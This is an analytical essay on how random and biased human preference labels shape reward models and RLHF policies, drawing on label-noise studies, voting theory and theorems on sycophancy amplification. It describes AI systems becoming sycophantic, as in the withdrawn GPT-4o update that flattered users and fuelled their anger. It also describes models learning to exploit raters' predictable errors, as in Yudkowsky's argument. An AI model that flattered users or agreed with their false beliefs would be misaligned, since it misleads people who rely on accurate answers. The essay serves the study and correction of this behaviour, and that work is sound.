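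When 50% of the labels were flipped, leaving no information in them, Wu's models scored longer answers higher rather than scoring at random. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for models trained on the original labels. Wu also had the models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model trained on 50% flipped labels chose no better than chance, but the scores it gave to its own choices rose steadily with the number of answers available, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen improvement.

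Other experiments show larger losses of accuracy. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets. For HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they tested it on held-out comparisons from the same source. For Skywork-Reward, they used RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons for reward models.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent α | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Skywork-Reward |
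|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.1% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 66.5% | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 60.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than two points on HH-RLHF but by more than fourteen on Skywork-Reward, where the model had the highest accuracy and therefore the most to lose. The equivalent α in the table assumes that every original label was informed, which isn't guaranteed for any of these datasets. If only 60% of the original labels were informed and the rest were random, flipping 20% would reduce the true share of informed labels to 0.36. A dataset that is already noisy can therefore look robust because it has less signal for further noise to remove.

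*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closest to adding random raters. It used 8,677 comparisons that raters had graded on a seven-point preference scale, and replaced a growing fraction of the grades with random ones. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench fell from 84% to 80% with a quarter of the grades replaced, and to 76% with half. It was still 72% with three quarters replaced, when only about 2,200 original grades remained among 6,500 random ones. With all of them replaced, it was 53%, close to chance.

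The average doesn't show the large differences between kinds of comparison. With three quarters of the labels random, accuracy on safety questions was still 74%, down from 90%, while on the harder chat questions it fell from 73% to 55%. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety have a clearer signal. The individual figures are unsteady, though. Accuracy on reasoning was 62% with half the labels random and 72% with three quarters random, and the added noise is very unlikely to have caused that increase. The model in this study was also designed to predict the grades, and a plain Bradley–Terry model might respond differently.

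Sun and colleagues found that the training method also matters. They had a trusted reward model label 40,000 comparisons at error rates between 5% and 38%, with more errors on close pairs. Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, their performance fell more than that of ordinary classifiers, which treat each answer separately and predict whether the rater chose it.

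Claims of robustness beyond the theoretical limit need a different explanation. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that its reward model, which scores answers against written criteria, kept some ability to rank answers with 50% of the labels flipped, while a Bradley–Terry model fell to chance. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information about which answer is better, so any remaining ability must come from the model's earlier training. *PaTaRM* attributes part of the resilience to this.

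More data eventually compensates for random labels, though the returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the improvement a policy can get from M comparisons grows at most in proportion to √log(1 + 2fM), where f is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit applies to both perfect and noisy labels, and the predicted growth fitted both in the paper's experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. As a rough guide, an informed share of 0.1 makes 300,000 labels worth about 3,000 good ones. The limit on improvement is only a fifth lower for 3,000 labels than for 300,000 if every answer is relevant to every prompt, but nearly a third lower if only one in a hundred is.

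### When random errors do not cancel

Errors can cancel only if the dataset contains enough similar comparisons. If it has only 50 comparisons about drug interactions and α is 0.1, about five of the labels are informed, and the model learns the right sign about 71% of the time. Adding comparisons on other topics helps only if they teach the model something about drugs. How widely a label generalizes depends on what it is about. A preference for citing a source may carry over from medicine to law, but the fact that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin implies little about whether another painkiller is. Labels about the other painkiller can correct errors about ibuprofen only if the model already relates the two drugs correctly.

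The labels also have to be independent, but labels from the same contractor's ranking are not. If each contractor ranks nine answers, a topic's 420 labels may come from only a dozen people. At α = 0.1, on average about one of them would be informed.

A reward model can also memorise random labels, because neural networks are large enough to fit every label in a dataset. When each comparison has only one label, no second label contradicts a wrong one. The loss keeps falling as the model widens the score difference in favour of the answer the rater chose, so training pushes the model to treat a guess as a certainty. If a model then judged a new drug question by the single most similar comparison it had memorised, it would be right 54% of the time. Using the same labels, a model that averaged over 1,000 comparisons would be right more than 99% of the time.

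How much reward models memorise seems to vary. Zhang and colleagues describe models that overfit to noisy comparisons. They sorted the comparisons in HH-RLHF by how easily a reward model fitted them during training, and found that policies did better with a reward model trained on the easiest half than with one trained on the full dataset. But in the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, a model trained entirely on random labels barely improved even on its training data after five passes.

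Stopping training early can limit the damage from random labels. Priebe and colleagues cite research which found that correctly labelled examples dominate early training, when their gradients agree, and that wrong labels dominate later, once the network has fitted most of the correct ones. If a developer stops between these phases, the random labels still mostly cancel out and the model memorises few of them. To find that point, the developer needs test comparisons with trustworthy labels, because accuracy on the training labels keeps rising as the model memorises the random ones.

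## How a shared bias overturns the informed group

When the eight uninformed raters in the warfarin vote pick at random, the warning wins about 75% of the time. Suppose instead that the longer, kinder answer appeals to all eight, so that each picks it with probability 0.75, a bias b of 0.25. The warning now wins only about 22% of the time. A larger vote makes this worse. With 20 informed raters and 80 biased ones, the warning wins less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% when the 80 pick at random.

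### The break-even point

If votes count as +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one, a biased rater's vote has a mean of −2b instead of zero. When k informed raters who are always right face n biased ones, the expected margin is

k − 2bn

The variance of each biased vote is 1 − 4b², which is close to one unless the bias is large, so

P(majority is right) ≈ Φ( (k − 2bn) / √(n(1 − 4b²)) )

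The expected margin reaches zero when n is k/(2b). Beyond that point, the informed group loses more often than it wins. For 100 informed raters, the limits are:

| Bias b | Break-even number of uninformed raters | Largest number outweighed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 3,700 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,000 | 1,650 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 600 |
| 10 points | 500 | 350 |

Adding random raters lowers the majority's accuracy towards 50% but never below it, whereas adding biased raters can push it below 50% and towards zero. With 100 informed raters and a bias of 5 points, the majority is right 98.8% of the time when there are 500 biased raters, 50% of the time when there are 1,000, 1.2% of the time when there are 2,000, and about once in a million votes when there are 4,000.

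In a large crowd, even a tiny bias matters, because the lead it produces grows in proportion to the number of raters, n, while chance fluctuations grow only with √n. Among 3,700 random raters, chance typically gives one answer a lead of 61 votes, and a bias of 0.8 percentage points produces a lead of the same size. A bias of one point, which means picking the worse answer 51 times in 100, lowers the success rate of 100 informed raters in that crowd from 95% to 67%. This bias is very hard to tell from guessing. A developer would need about 6,800 labels from such raters on gold comparisons for the worse answers to have a 95% chance of leading.

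Making the informed group larger also helps much less than it does against random raters. At a bias of 5 points, an increase from 100 informed raters to 1,000 raises the number they can outweigh from 600 to about 8,500, a factor of 14 instead of 100. In very large crowds the relation becomes simply proportional, and the informed share has to exceed a fixed minimum:

α > 2b / (1 + 2b)

The minimum share of informed raters is 2% for a bias of one percentage point, 9% for 5 points and 17% for 10 points. If the uninformed raters always pick the worse answer, the informed raters need a majority. These figures assume that informed raters never make mistakes. If each is right with probability q, the number of biased raters they can offset is multiplied by 2q − 1. At a bias of 5 points, 100 informed raters who are right 80% of the time can offset 600 biased raters, compared with 1,000 if they are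 always right.

### Caplan's case against the miracle

Economists who rely on the miracle of aggregation often imagine a very small informed group. Caplan describes an electorate in which 99% of voters choose at random and the remaining 1% decide the result. By the formula above, a bias of just over half a percentage point among the 99% would defeat the informed 1%.

He argues that real biases are much larger than that. Voters' errors "do not cancel each other out; they compound", he writes in his essay for Cato Unbound. His main evidence is a survey that asked 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions about the economy. 47% of the public said that too many immigrants were a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of the economists said this was not a reason at all. The public was also more suspicious of markets and more pessimistic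 about the economy.

This gap is evidence of public error only if the economists are right. Caplan examined two common explanations for why they might be wrong: that they are well off and have secure jobs, and that they lean to the right. Personal circumstances accounted for less than 20% of the gap, and adjusting for ideology widened it slightly, because the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat. He concedes that this does not prove the economists right, though he thinks it makes that more likely. A developer who uses experts to measure the bias of ordinary raters also has to judge whether the experts are right.

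Crowds do well on some questions, as Caplan acknowledges. The average of the 787 entries in a contest to judge an ox's weight was one pound off, and on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, the audience's most popular answer was right 91% of the time. But the same people can err randomly about oxen and systematically about trade, so a crowd's success on one kind of question doesn't show that it can be trusted on another.

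### A vote in the laboratory

Condorcet suspected that a voter who does worse than chance must be influenced by some prejudice. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The dark side of the vote*, tested what happens when a group shares one. They gave students in Copenhagen 30 quiz questions with two possible answers each. For every question, they sorted the students into new groups of five and paid each member if the group's majority was right. Eight questions were misleading, meaning that at most 40% of the students who answered alone in a separate session had got them right. In some sessions, students could revise their answers after seeing how earlier participants had voted.

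| Questions | Individual voters right | Majorities of five right | Majorities right after seeing earlier votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 87% | 97% |
| Hard | 50% | 53% | 41% |
| Misleading | 36% | 28% | 8% |

Voting improved accuracy on the easy questions and reduced it on the misleading ones. The drop from 36% to 28% is only borderline statistically significant, but its size is close to what the theory predicts. If five people vote independently and each is right 36% of the time, their majority should be right 25% of the time. With individual accuracy of 76%, the majority should be right 91% of the time. Both observed figures are slightly closer to 50%, as expected when some questions in a category are harder than others.

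Seeing earlier votes had a much larger and statistically unambiguous effect. It made majorities more accurate on easy questions and far less accurate on misleading ones. The same could happen to raters who discuss comparisons or can see each other's labels.

Morton and colleagues also tried a remedy in other sessions, telling students what percentage of earlier voters had answered correctly, but not what the answer was. A student who learns that most people got a question wrong should distrust her first impression and switch. Some students apparently did, but the majorities were right on only 29% of the misleading questions, hardly more than without the information.

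### Correlated errors and the effective number of raters

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) illustrate correlated errors with the example of a government that asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming. The economists never talk to each other, but they all read the same published data, which may lead most of them to the right answer on one occasion and the wrong answer on another.

Suppose the uninformed raters are right half the time over all comparisons, but any two of their votes on the same comparison have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total is then

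n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

instead of n. Once n is much larger than 1/ρ, the standard deviation is close to n√ρ, so it grows in proportion to the number of raters instead of its square root. With k = 100, n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 105 votes instead of 32. The majority is right about 83% of the time, compared with 99.9% if the raters were independent. In very large crowds with this correlation, the informed raters must number about 16% of the uninformed to win 95% of the time.

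The effective number of raters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the number of independent raters whose average vote would vary as much as that of the n correlated raters. At ρ = 0.01, a thousand raters are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to 100. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many raters are added. Correlation this weak matters little for a small panel, since ten raters are still equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, but at ρ = 0.2 they are equivalent to only 3.6.

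These results assume that the vote total is normally distributed, but whether it is depends on why the votes are correlated. Suppose each uninformed rater has a 10% chance of following a popular web page and otherwise guesses, and the page is right about half of all drugs. This also produces a correlation of 0.01. When the page is right, about 100 of the 1,000 uninformed raters follow it to the better answer. When it is wrong, they vote for the worse answer and offset the 100 informed raters. The majority is then right about 75% of the time, instead of 83%. In a very large crowd, the informed raters almost always win if they number even slightly more than 10% of the uninformed, but a smaller informed group loses whenever the page is wrong.

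On any one drug, the web page creates a bias of 5 points, either towards the better answer or away from it. Correlated errors of this kind are a bias whose direction changes between comparisons. If a bias of size b is equally likely to point either way, the correlation is 4b².

Copying within small groups is less harmful. When random raters copy each other in groups of ten, each vote is correlated with only nine others, however large the crowd. With 1,000 raters, this has nearly the same effect as a correlation of 0.01 between all of them. With 10,000, the standard deviation is 316 votes for the small groups and 1,005 for the correlation between all raters. Pivato (2017) proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that, under mild conditions, a large vote still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters (how strongly their votes move together) becomes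 small as the electorate grows. This holds for small groups of copiers, but not when a tenth of all raters follow the same web page. He also cites a proof by Dietrich and List that voters who all draw on a few unreliable sources can never be more reliable than those sources.

The accuracy of a very large vote then depends on how often the shared influence helps. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider voters who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with equal numbers of each. A single voter is right 74% of the time on average. A majority of 1,001 such voters gets almost every easy problem right but only 26% of the difficult ones, for an average of 63%. With 10,001 voters the average falls to 51%, and it approaches one half, the proportion of easy problems, as the number of voters grows. A large majority can therefore be less accurate than a single voter,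 even when average competence is well above one half, if errors are concentrated on particular problems.

A reward model fitted to one label per comparison is affected much less, as long as the web page understates the risks of some drugs and overstates the risks of others. Developers who expect this kind of error can therefore learn more about a topic from labels on many different comparisons than from repeated labels on a few. This advantage disappears if the page understates the risks of most drugs, because the errors are then in the same direction in every comparison.

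### When the reward model prefers the wrong answer

To include a bias in the mixture formula for reward-model training, suppose that informed raters supply a share α of the labels and pick the better answer with probability p, while the others pick it with probability ½ − b. A label then favours the better answer with probability

½ + α(p − ½) − b(1 − α)

This falls below one half, and the model learns to prefer the worse answer, when

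2b(1 − α) > α(2p − 1)

At α = 0.1 and p = 0.9, it takes a shared bias of 4.4 points to overturn the informed group. Among 1,000 labels on drug interactions, the 100 informed raters would still give 90 labels for the warning and 10 against. With a bias of 5 points, the other 900 would split 405 to 495, so the warning would lose 495 to 505 on average.

Collecting more labels from the same crowd would make the mistake more likely. On average, the warning falls 5 labels short of half, but its count typically varies by about 16 between datasets, so about 38% of datasets would favour the warning. That share falls to 16% with 10,000 labels and to less than 0.1% with 100,000.

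The bias needed to reverse the order depends strongly on the informed share:

| Informed share α | Bias that reverses the order (p = 0.9) | Score difference without bias | Score difference at a bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 points | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 points | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 points | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 points | 0.02 | −0.18 |

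In the earlier example, α was 0.5 for programming questions and 0.05 for drug interactions. A 5-point bias barely affects the programming scores but reverses the drug interaction scores. Bias reverses scores first on topics where informed raters are scarce, and these are also the topics where the developer is least likely to have someone who would notice.

A real reward model can also learn about length separately from correctness. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of all comparisons, and uninformed raters always lean towards the longer answer by 5 points. At α = 0.1, the label favours the better answer 58.5% of the time when that answer is longer, and 49.5% of the time when it is shorter. A model with one parameter for each quality adds 0.16 to an answer's score for being correct and 0.18 for being longer. The informed raters' contribution to the correctness score is no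 smaller than if the others had chosen at random, but a longer, incorrect answer still scores 0.02 higher than a shorter, correct one.

Testing the model on more labels from the same raters would not expose the problem. A model that always scores the longer answer higher matches 54.5% of their labels, while one that always scores the correct answer higher matches 54%. A developer who compared the two by accuracy on held-out labels would choose the first, which is right only half the time.

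If nearly all the wrong answers about drugs are the longer ones, the labels on that topic cannot separate the effect of correctness from that of length. The model then depends on what it learned elsewhere, including how length affected preferences in comparisons on other topics.

### Simulated raters with patterned errors

Simulations offer some support for the claim that systematic errors do more damage than random ones, but few test the kind of bias in these formulas. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play 14 raters, such as a professor and a child, who scored answers from 0 to 10. They trained a small model to predict these scores from the verdicts of ten automated judges, then corrupted a growing share of the training scores. Without corruption, the small model explained about 57% of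 the variance in the scores. It still explained more than 50% when 30% of the simulated raters had large random errors, but less than 40% when half of them had a systematic bias.

Those two results come from different levels of corruption, so they can't be compared directly. The biased raters also scored every answer up to two points too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. Neither habit would change which of two answers a rater prefers, so asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them would have removed much of the problem that Sprejer and colleagues found.

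In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) had a program compare clips of simulated robots learning to walk or run, then flipped between 10% and 40% of its labels. They either chose the labels uniformly at random or concentrated the flips on certain pairs, such as those with similar motions or nearly equal scores from the reward model. They then trained the robots with a method designed to filter out uniform noise and measured the robots' performance.

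The concentrated errors often did more harm than uniform ones, and at a noise level of 10% they did so in 83% of the cases. With 40% of labels flipped, a simulated running robot scored 309 under uniform noise but 2 when the flips fell on pairs whose two options the reward model scored almost equally. The filtering method looks for labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability, and on such pairs a wrong label is about as probable under the model as a right one.

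There were also clear exceptions. A walking robot trained with 40% noise scored 360 when the flipped labels fell on similar motions and 120 when they were uniform. Confusing two motions of nearly equal quality does little harm, since either is almost as good to imitate. The same pattern appeared when a small vision-language model, which can judge images, replaced the program as rater. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, it mislabeled 46% of comparisons, mostly between similar images. Training still reached a score of −201, while uniform noise at the same rate led to −2,237, a complete failure. In a harder task, steering a robot arm to push a football into a goal, the model made mistakes at the same rate and training failed.

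The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm raters do. Raters who are wrong about 5% of pairs may do more harm than raters who are wrong about 46%, if the 5% are pairs about dangerous drug combinations and the less accurate raters still recognise the serious mistakes. In most of these simulations, however, the features of a pair determined only how likely the rater was to make a mistake. None of the raters had a fixed preference for one kind of motion, which would be the closest equivalent to a preference for long answers.

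### Yudkowsky's claim and Davis's question

This distinction is central to a dispute about whether human feedback can keep powerful AI systems safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors that can be described briefly. The model that best predicts their choices must then predict these errors too, and give high scores to answers that cause them. In his view, a sufficiently powerful system that maximised those scores would kill the raters.

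The writer Zack Davis asked how this argument fits with evidence that neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. He wondered why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance.

Davis partly answered his own question when he noted that the digit result holds as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any wrong one. With ten digits and twenty random labels per correct one, the correct digit receives an average of three labels out of 21 and each wrong digit receives two. If one wrong digit received more than 15% of the random labels instead of 10%, it would become the most common label. With only two possible answers, the wrong one would need just over 52.5% of the random labels instead of 50%. The experiment shows that networks can extract a weak signal from a great deal of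 noise, but when a shared bias outweighs the informed raters, the strongest signal favours the wrong answer.

The arithmetic also supports Yudkowsky's claim about prediction. In the example with separate parameters for correctness and length, a model that ignored length would predict a 54% preference for the better answer in every comparison. Including length lowers the usual loss by only about 0.004 per label, out of a total of about 0.69. The improvement accumulates, so after about 740 labels the recorded choices are typically 20 times as probable under the model that includes the raters' bias. Random errors have no pattern that a model could use to improve its predictions.

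It is harder to say how strongly training favours the biased model in practice. Davis points out that language models acquire most of their abilities from ordinary text before they see any ratings. A pretrained model may already represent whether a medical claim is true, and with few labels it might rely on that instead of learning the raters' weaknesses. His critics reply that ordinary text also teaches a model what people find persuasive, which makes raters' errors easier to predict. The formulas cannot show which view is right, because they describe the preferences in the data and not how a network generalises from them to new answers.

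At a bias of 5 points and an informed share of 0.1, the reward model prefers the wrong answer about drugs by only 0.02, and the policy starts out close to a base policy that may usually give the right one, so the result may not be fatal. Davis expects such errors to produce flattery more readily than threats or bribes, partly because training penalises large departures from the base policy. Whether this small advantage for the wrong answer remains harmless depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the reward model.

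## How optimising the reward enlarges a small bias

For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's score and β = 1/τ is the optimisation strength, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. (This β is unrelated to the one that describes a rater's reliability.) When one answer scores higher than another by a gap Δ, optimisation multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by e^(βΔ).

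Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in 80%. Raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one 55% of the time, which gives agreeable answers a score advantage of 0.20. Scores are otherwise equal.

| Optimisation strength β | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of agreeable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
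| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

At β = 10, the policy gives the wrong answer more often than the raters preferred it, and at β = 20 it almost always gives the wrong answer. The advantage of 0.02 for wrong answers about drugs has a much smaller effect. From the same starting point of 20%, β = 10 raises the share of wrong answers only to 23%, and the share reaches one half at a β of about 69. On a topic where one rater in twenty is informed instead of one in ten, the same 5-point bias gives wrong answers an advantage of 0.11, and β = 10 raises their share to 43%.

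Harder optimisation offsets random errors, though it makes a shared bias worse. If one rater in ten is informed and the others guess, the correct answer still has a small reward advantage of 0.16. The share of wrong answers falls from 20% to only 18% at β = 1, but to 5% at β = 10.

Training in several rounds has the same effect as raising β. Suppose a policy optimised at β = 5 becomes the base policy for a second round at β = 5, with the same scores. The exponents add, and the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 41% after the first round and 65% after the second. The penalty in the second round does not prevent this, because it only measures the distance from the new base policy.

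OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread in a similar way. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users chose it, and the reward for that personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, such answers scored higher than other answers to the same problems. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not attribute this preference to human raters, but a bias that came from raters could spread in the same way.

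### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a policy agree with false beliefs more often. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem gives the exact change in the share of agreeing answers:

change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

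The covariance and the average are both taken over the base policy's answers. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. If the base policy agrees with probability p, the change equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average of e^(βr)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the example at β = 5, m₁ is 2.73, m₀ is 1 and the overall average is 1.35, so the change is 0.16 × 1.73 / 1.35, or about 20.5 percentage points.

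The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base policy nearly always gives the right answer. If the base policy agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, β = 10 would raise this to 7%. The increase would be 6 percentage points instead of 45, though wrong answers would still become seven times as common.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

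Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. In the example, the approximation gives an increase of 3.2 points at β = 1, close to the exact 3.4. At β = 10 it gives 32 points, well short of the exact 45.

The mean gap can also wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall under strong optimisation, because e^(βr) gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 5% of correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. The mean gap favours agreement, and at β = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 26%. At β = 2 the few high-scoring corrections reduce that share to 8%. A few agreeing answers with very high scores would instead increase it.

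Best-of-N selection, in which the developer draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, follows a similar rule:

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers are agreeing ones. If every agreeing answer scored higher than every correcting one, by however little, the developer would select an agreeing answer whenever the N candidates included one. With four candidates, that would happen 59% of the time. Real scores vary within each group. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and agreeing answers score 0.20 higher on average, best-of-16 raises the share of agreeing answers selected from 20% to about 26%, and best-of-64 raises it to about 28%.

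The best-of-N result describes the actual selection procedure, apart from ties. The formula for a trained policy assumes training reaches the optimum, which real reinforcement learning only approximates.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Raters affect the mean gap through their choices between agreeing and correcting answers. For each pair of such answers, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average these over the pairs the base policy would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean gap. It is 0.20 in the 55-to-45 example and, in general, positive when the raters' shared bias outweighs the informed group.

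Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose that for nine tenths of agreeing answers, raters prefer the answer to a correction 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so plainly wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, because the few heavy defeats lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it.

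That negative average is reassuring only if optimisation is extremely weak. Once β exceeds about 0.1, the policy agrees more often than it did before optimisation, and at β = 5 it agrees 63% of the time. Optimisation removes the plainly wrong answers and makes the more persuasive ones more common.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a weaker result for raters whose choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the mean gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average difference between the true and fitted probabilities on these pairs. With δ = 0.1 and average log-odds of 0.20, the result guarantees a positive gap only if ε is below 1.8 percentage points.

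Both results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and limited models could change the predicted effect.

They also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that confirms it, and the rater's beliefs always match the user's when they are the same person.

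### Evidence from reward models and policies

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either added a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three open reward models trained on human preferences, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

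All three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score at a similar rate, on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so they favoured correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues warn that the two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. Not every case of agreement was a factual error, since one question asked for the model's favourite colour and the user suggested blue.

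They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less common on the others. The gap measured on one set of answers therefore predicts how selection changes agreement in another. The experiment did not examine the labels used to train the reward models, so it does not show that raters caused the gap.

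Results for other reward models also vary. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) followed a 52-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and answers to suit the user, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that best-of-N selection with the reward model Starling-RM made answers less sycophantic as N grew. They suggest that truthfulness may have influenced the preferences used to train Starling-RM more than agreement did.

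Much of a model's sycophancy may also come from training before the preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

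These results are compatible with the covariance theorem, under which optimisation can raise or lower agreement. A high starting point also limits the possible increase. One model agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, and in the formula a gap of 0.20 at β = 5 would raise that only to 97%. But the results are evidence against attributing every sycophantic answer to biased raters.

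The origin may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only on ordinary text moved towards a wrong answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in to this objection more often than the model it came from.

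### A penalty for agreement

If a developer can identify agreement with false beliefs, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount λ from the score of every answer that shows it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest amount that stops optimisation from increasing such agreement on a given prompt:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the 55-to-45 example this is 0.20 at every β, which cancels the score advantage exactly and returns the share of wrong answers to 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the corrected one is closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that the original reward would have produced. The correction therefore preserves as much as possible of what the policy learned from the reward, but it does not reduce the base policy's own 20% share of wrong answers.

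Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps agreement from rising on average, although it can still rise on some prompts. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including when an answer only implies it. Strong optimisation may produce a policy that agrees in ways the detector misses.

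Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from Starling-RM's reward and found that best-of-N selection then reduced sycophancy faster than it did with the original scores.

### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Raters' working conditions could also produce a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Because many raters work for the same contractors under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

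In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, whose preference for comforting answers is 15 points higher than it would otherwise be. This raises the overall preference for those answers from 50% to 53% and creates a score gap of 0.12. At β = 10, that gap would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. They make clear that the figures are invented to show the mechanism, and nobody has measured the shift itself. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare answers.

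The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only developers and their contractors have. An outside audit could instead compare models' answers to 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. If raters' strain has affected the training data, unusually strong validation should appear mainly in answers about distress, not as a general increase in warmth.

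Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to pilot these measurements on three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model that Yang and colleagues also tested. The pilot can show whether the measurements are reliable. But GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the comparisons newly generated for Tülu 3's preference training, so a positive result would not show that strained raters caused the pattern. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues' findings on Tülu 3 reveal little about the effect of human bias.

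### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the change to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, said the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

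The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users were also rating answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the strongest bias.

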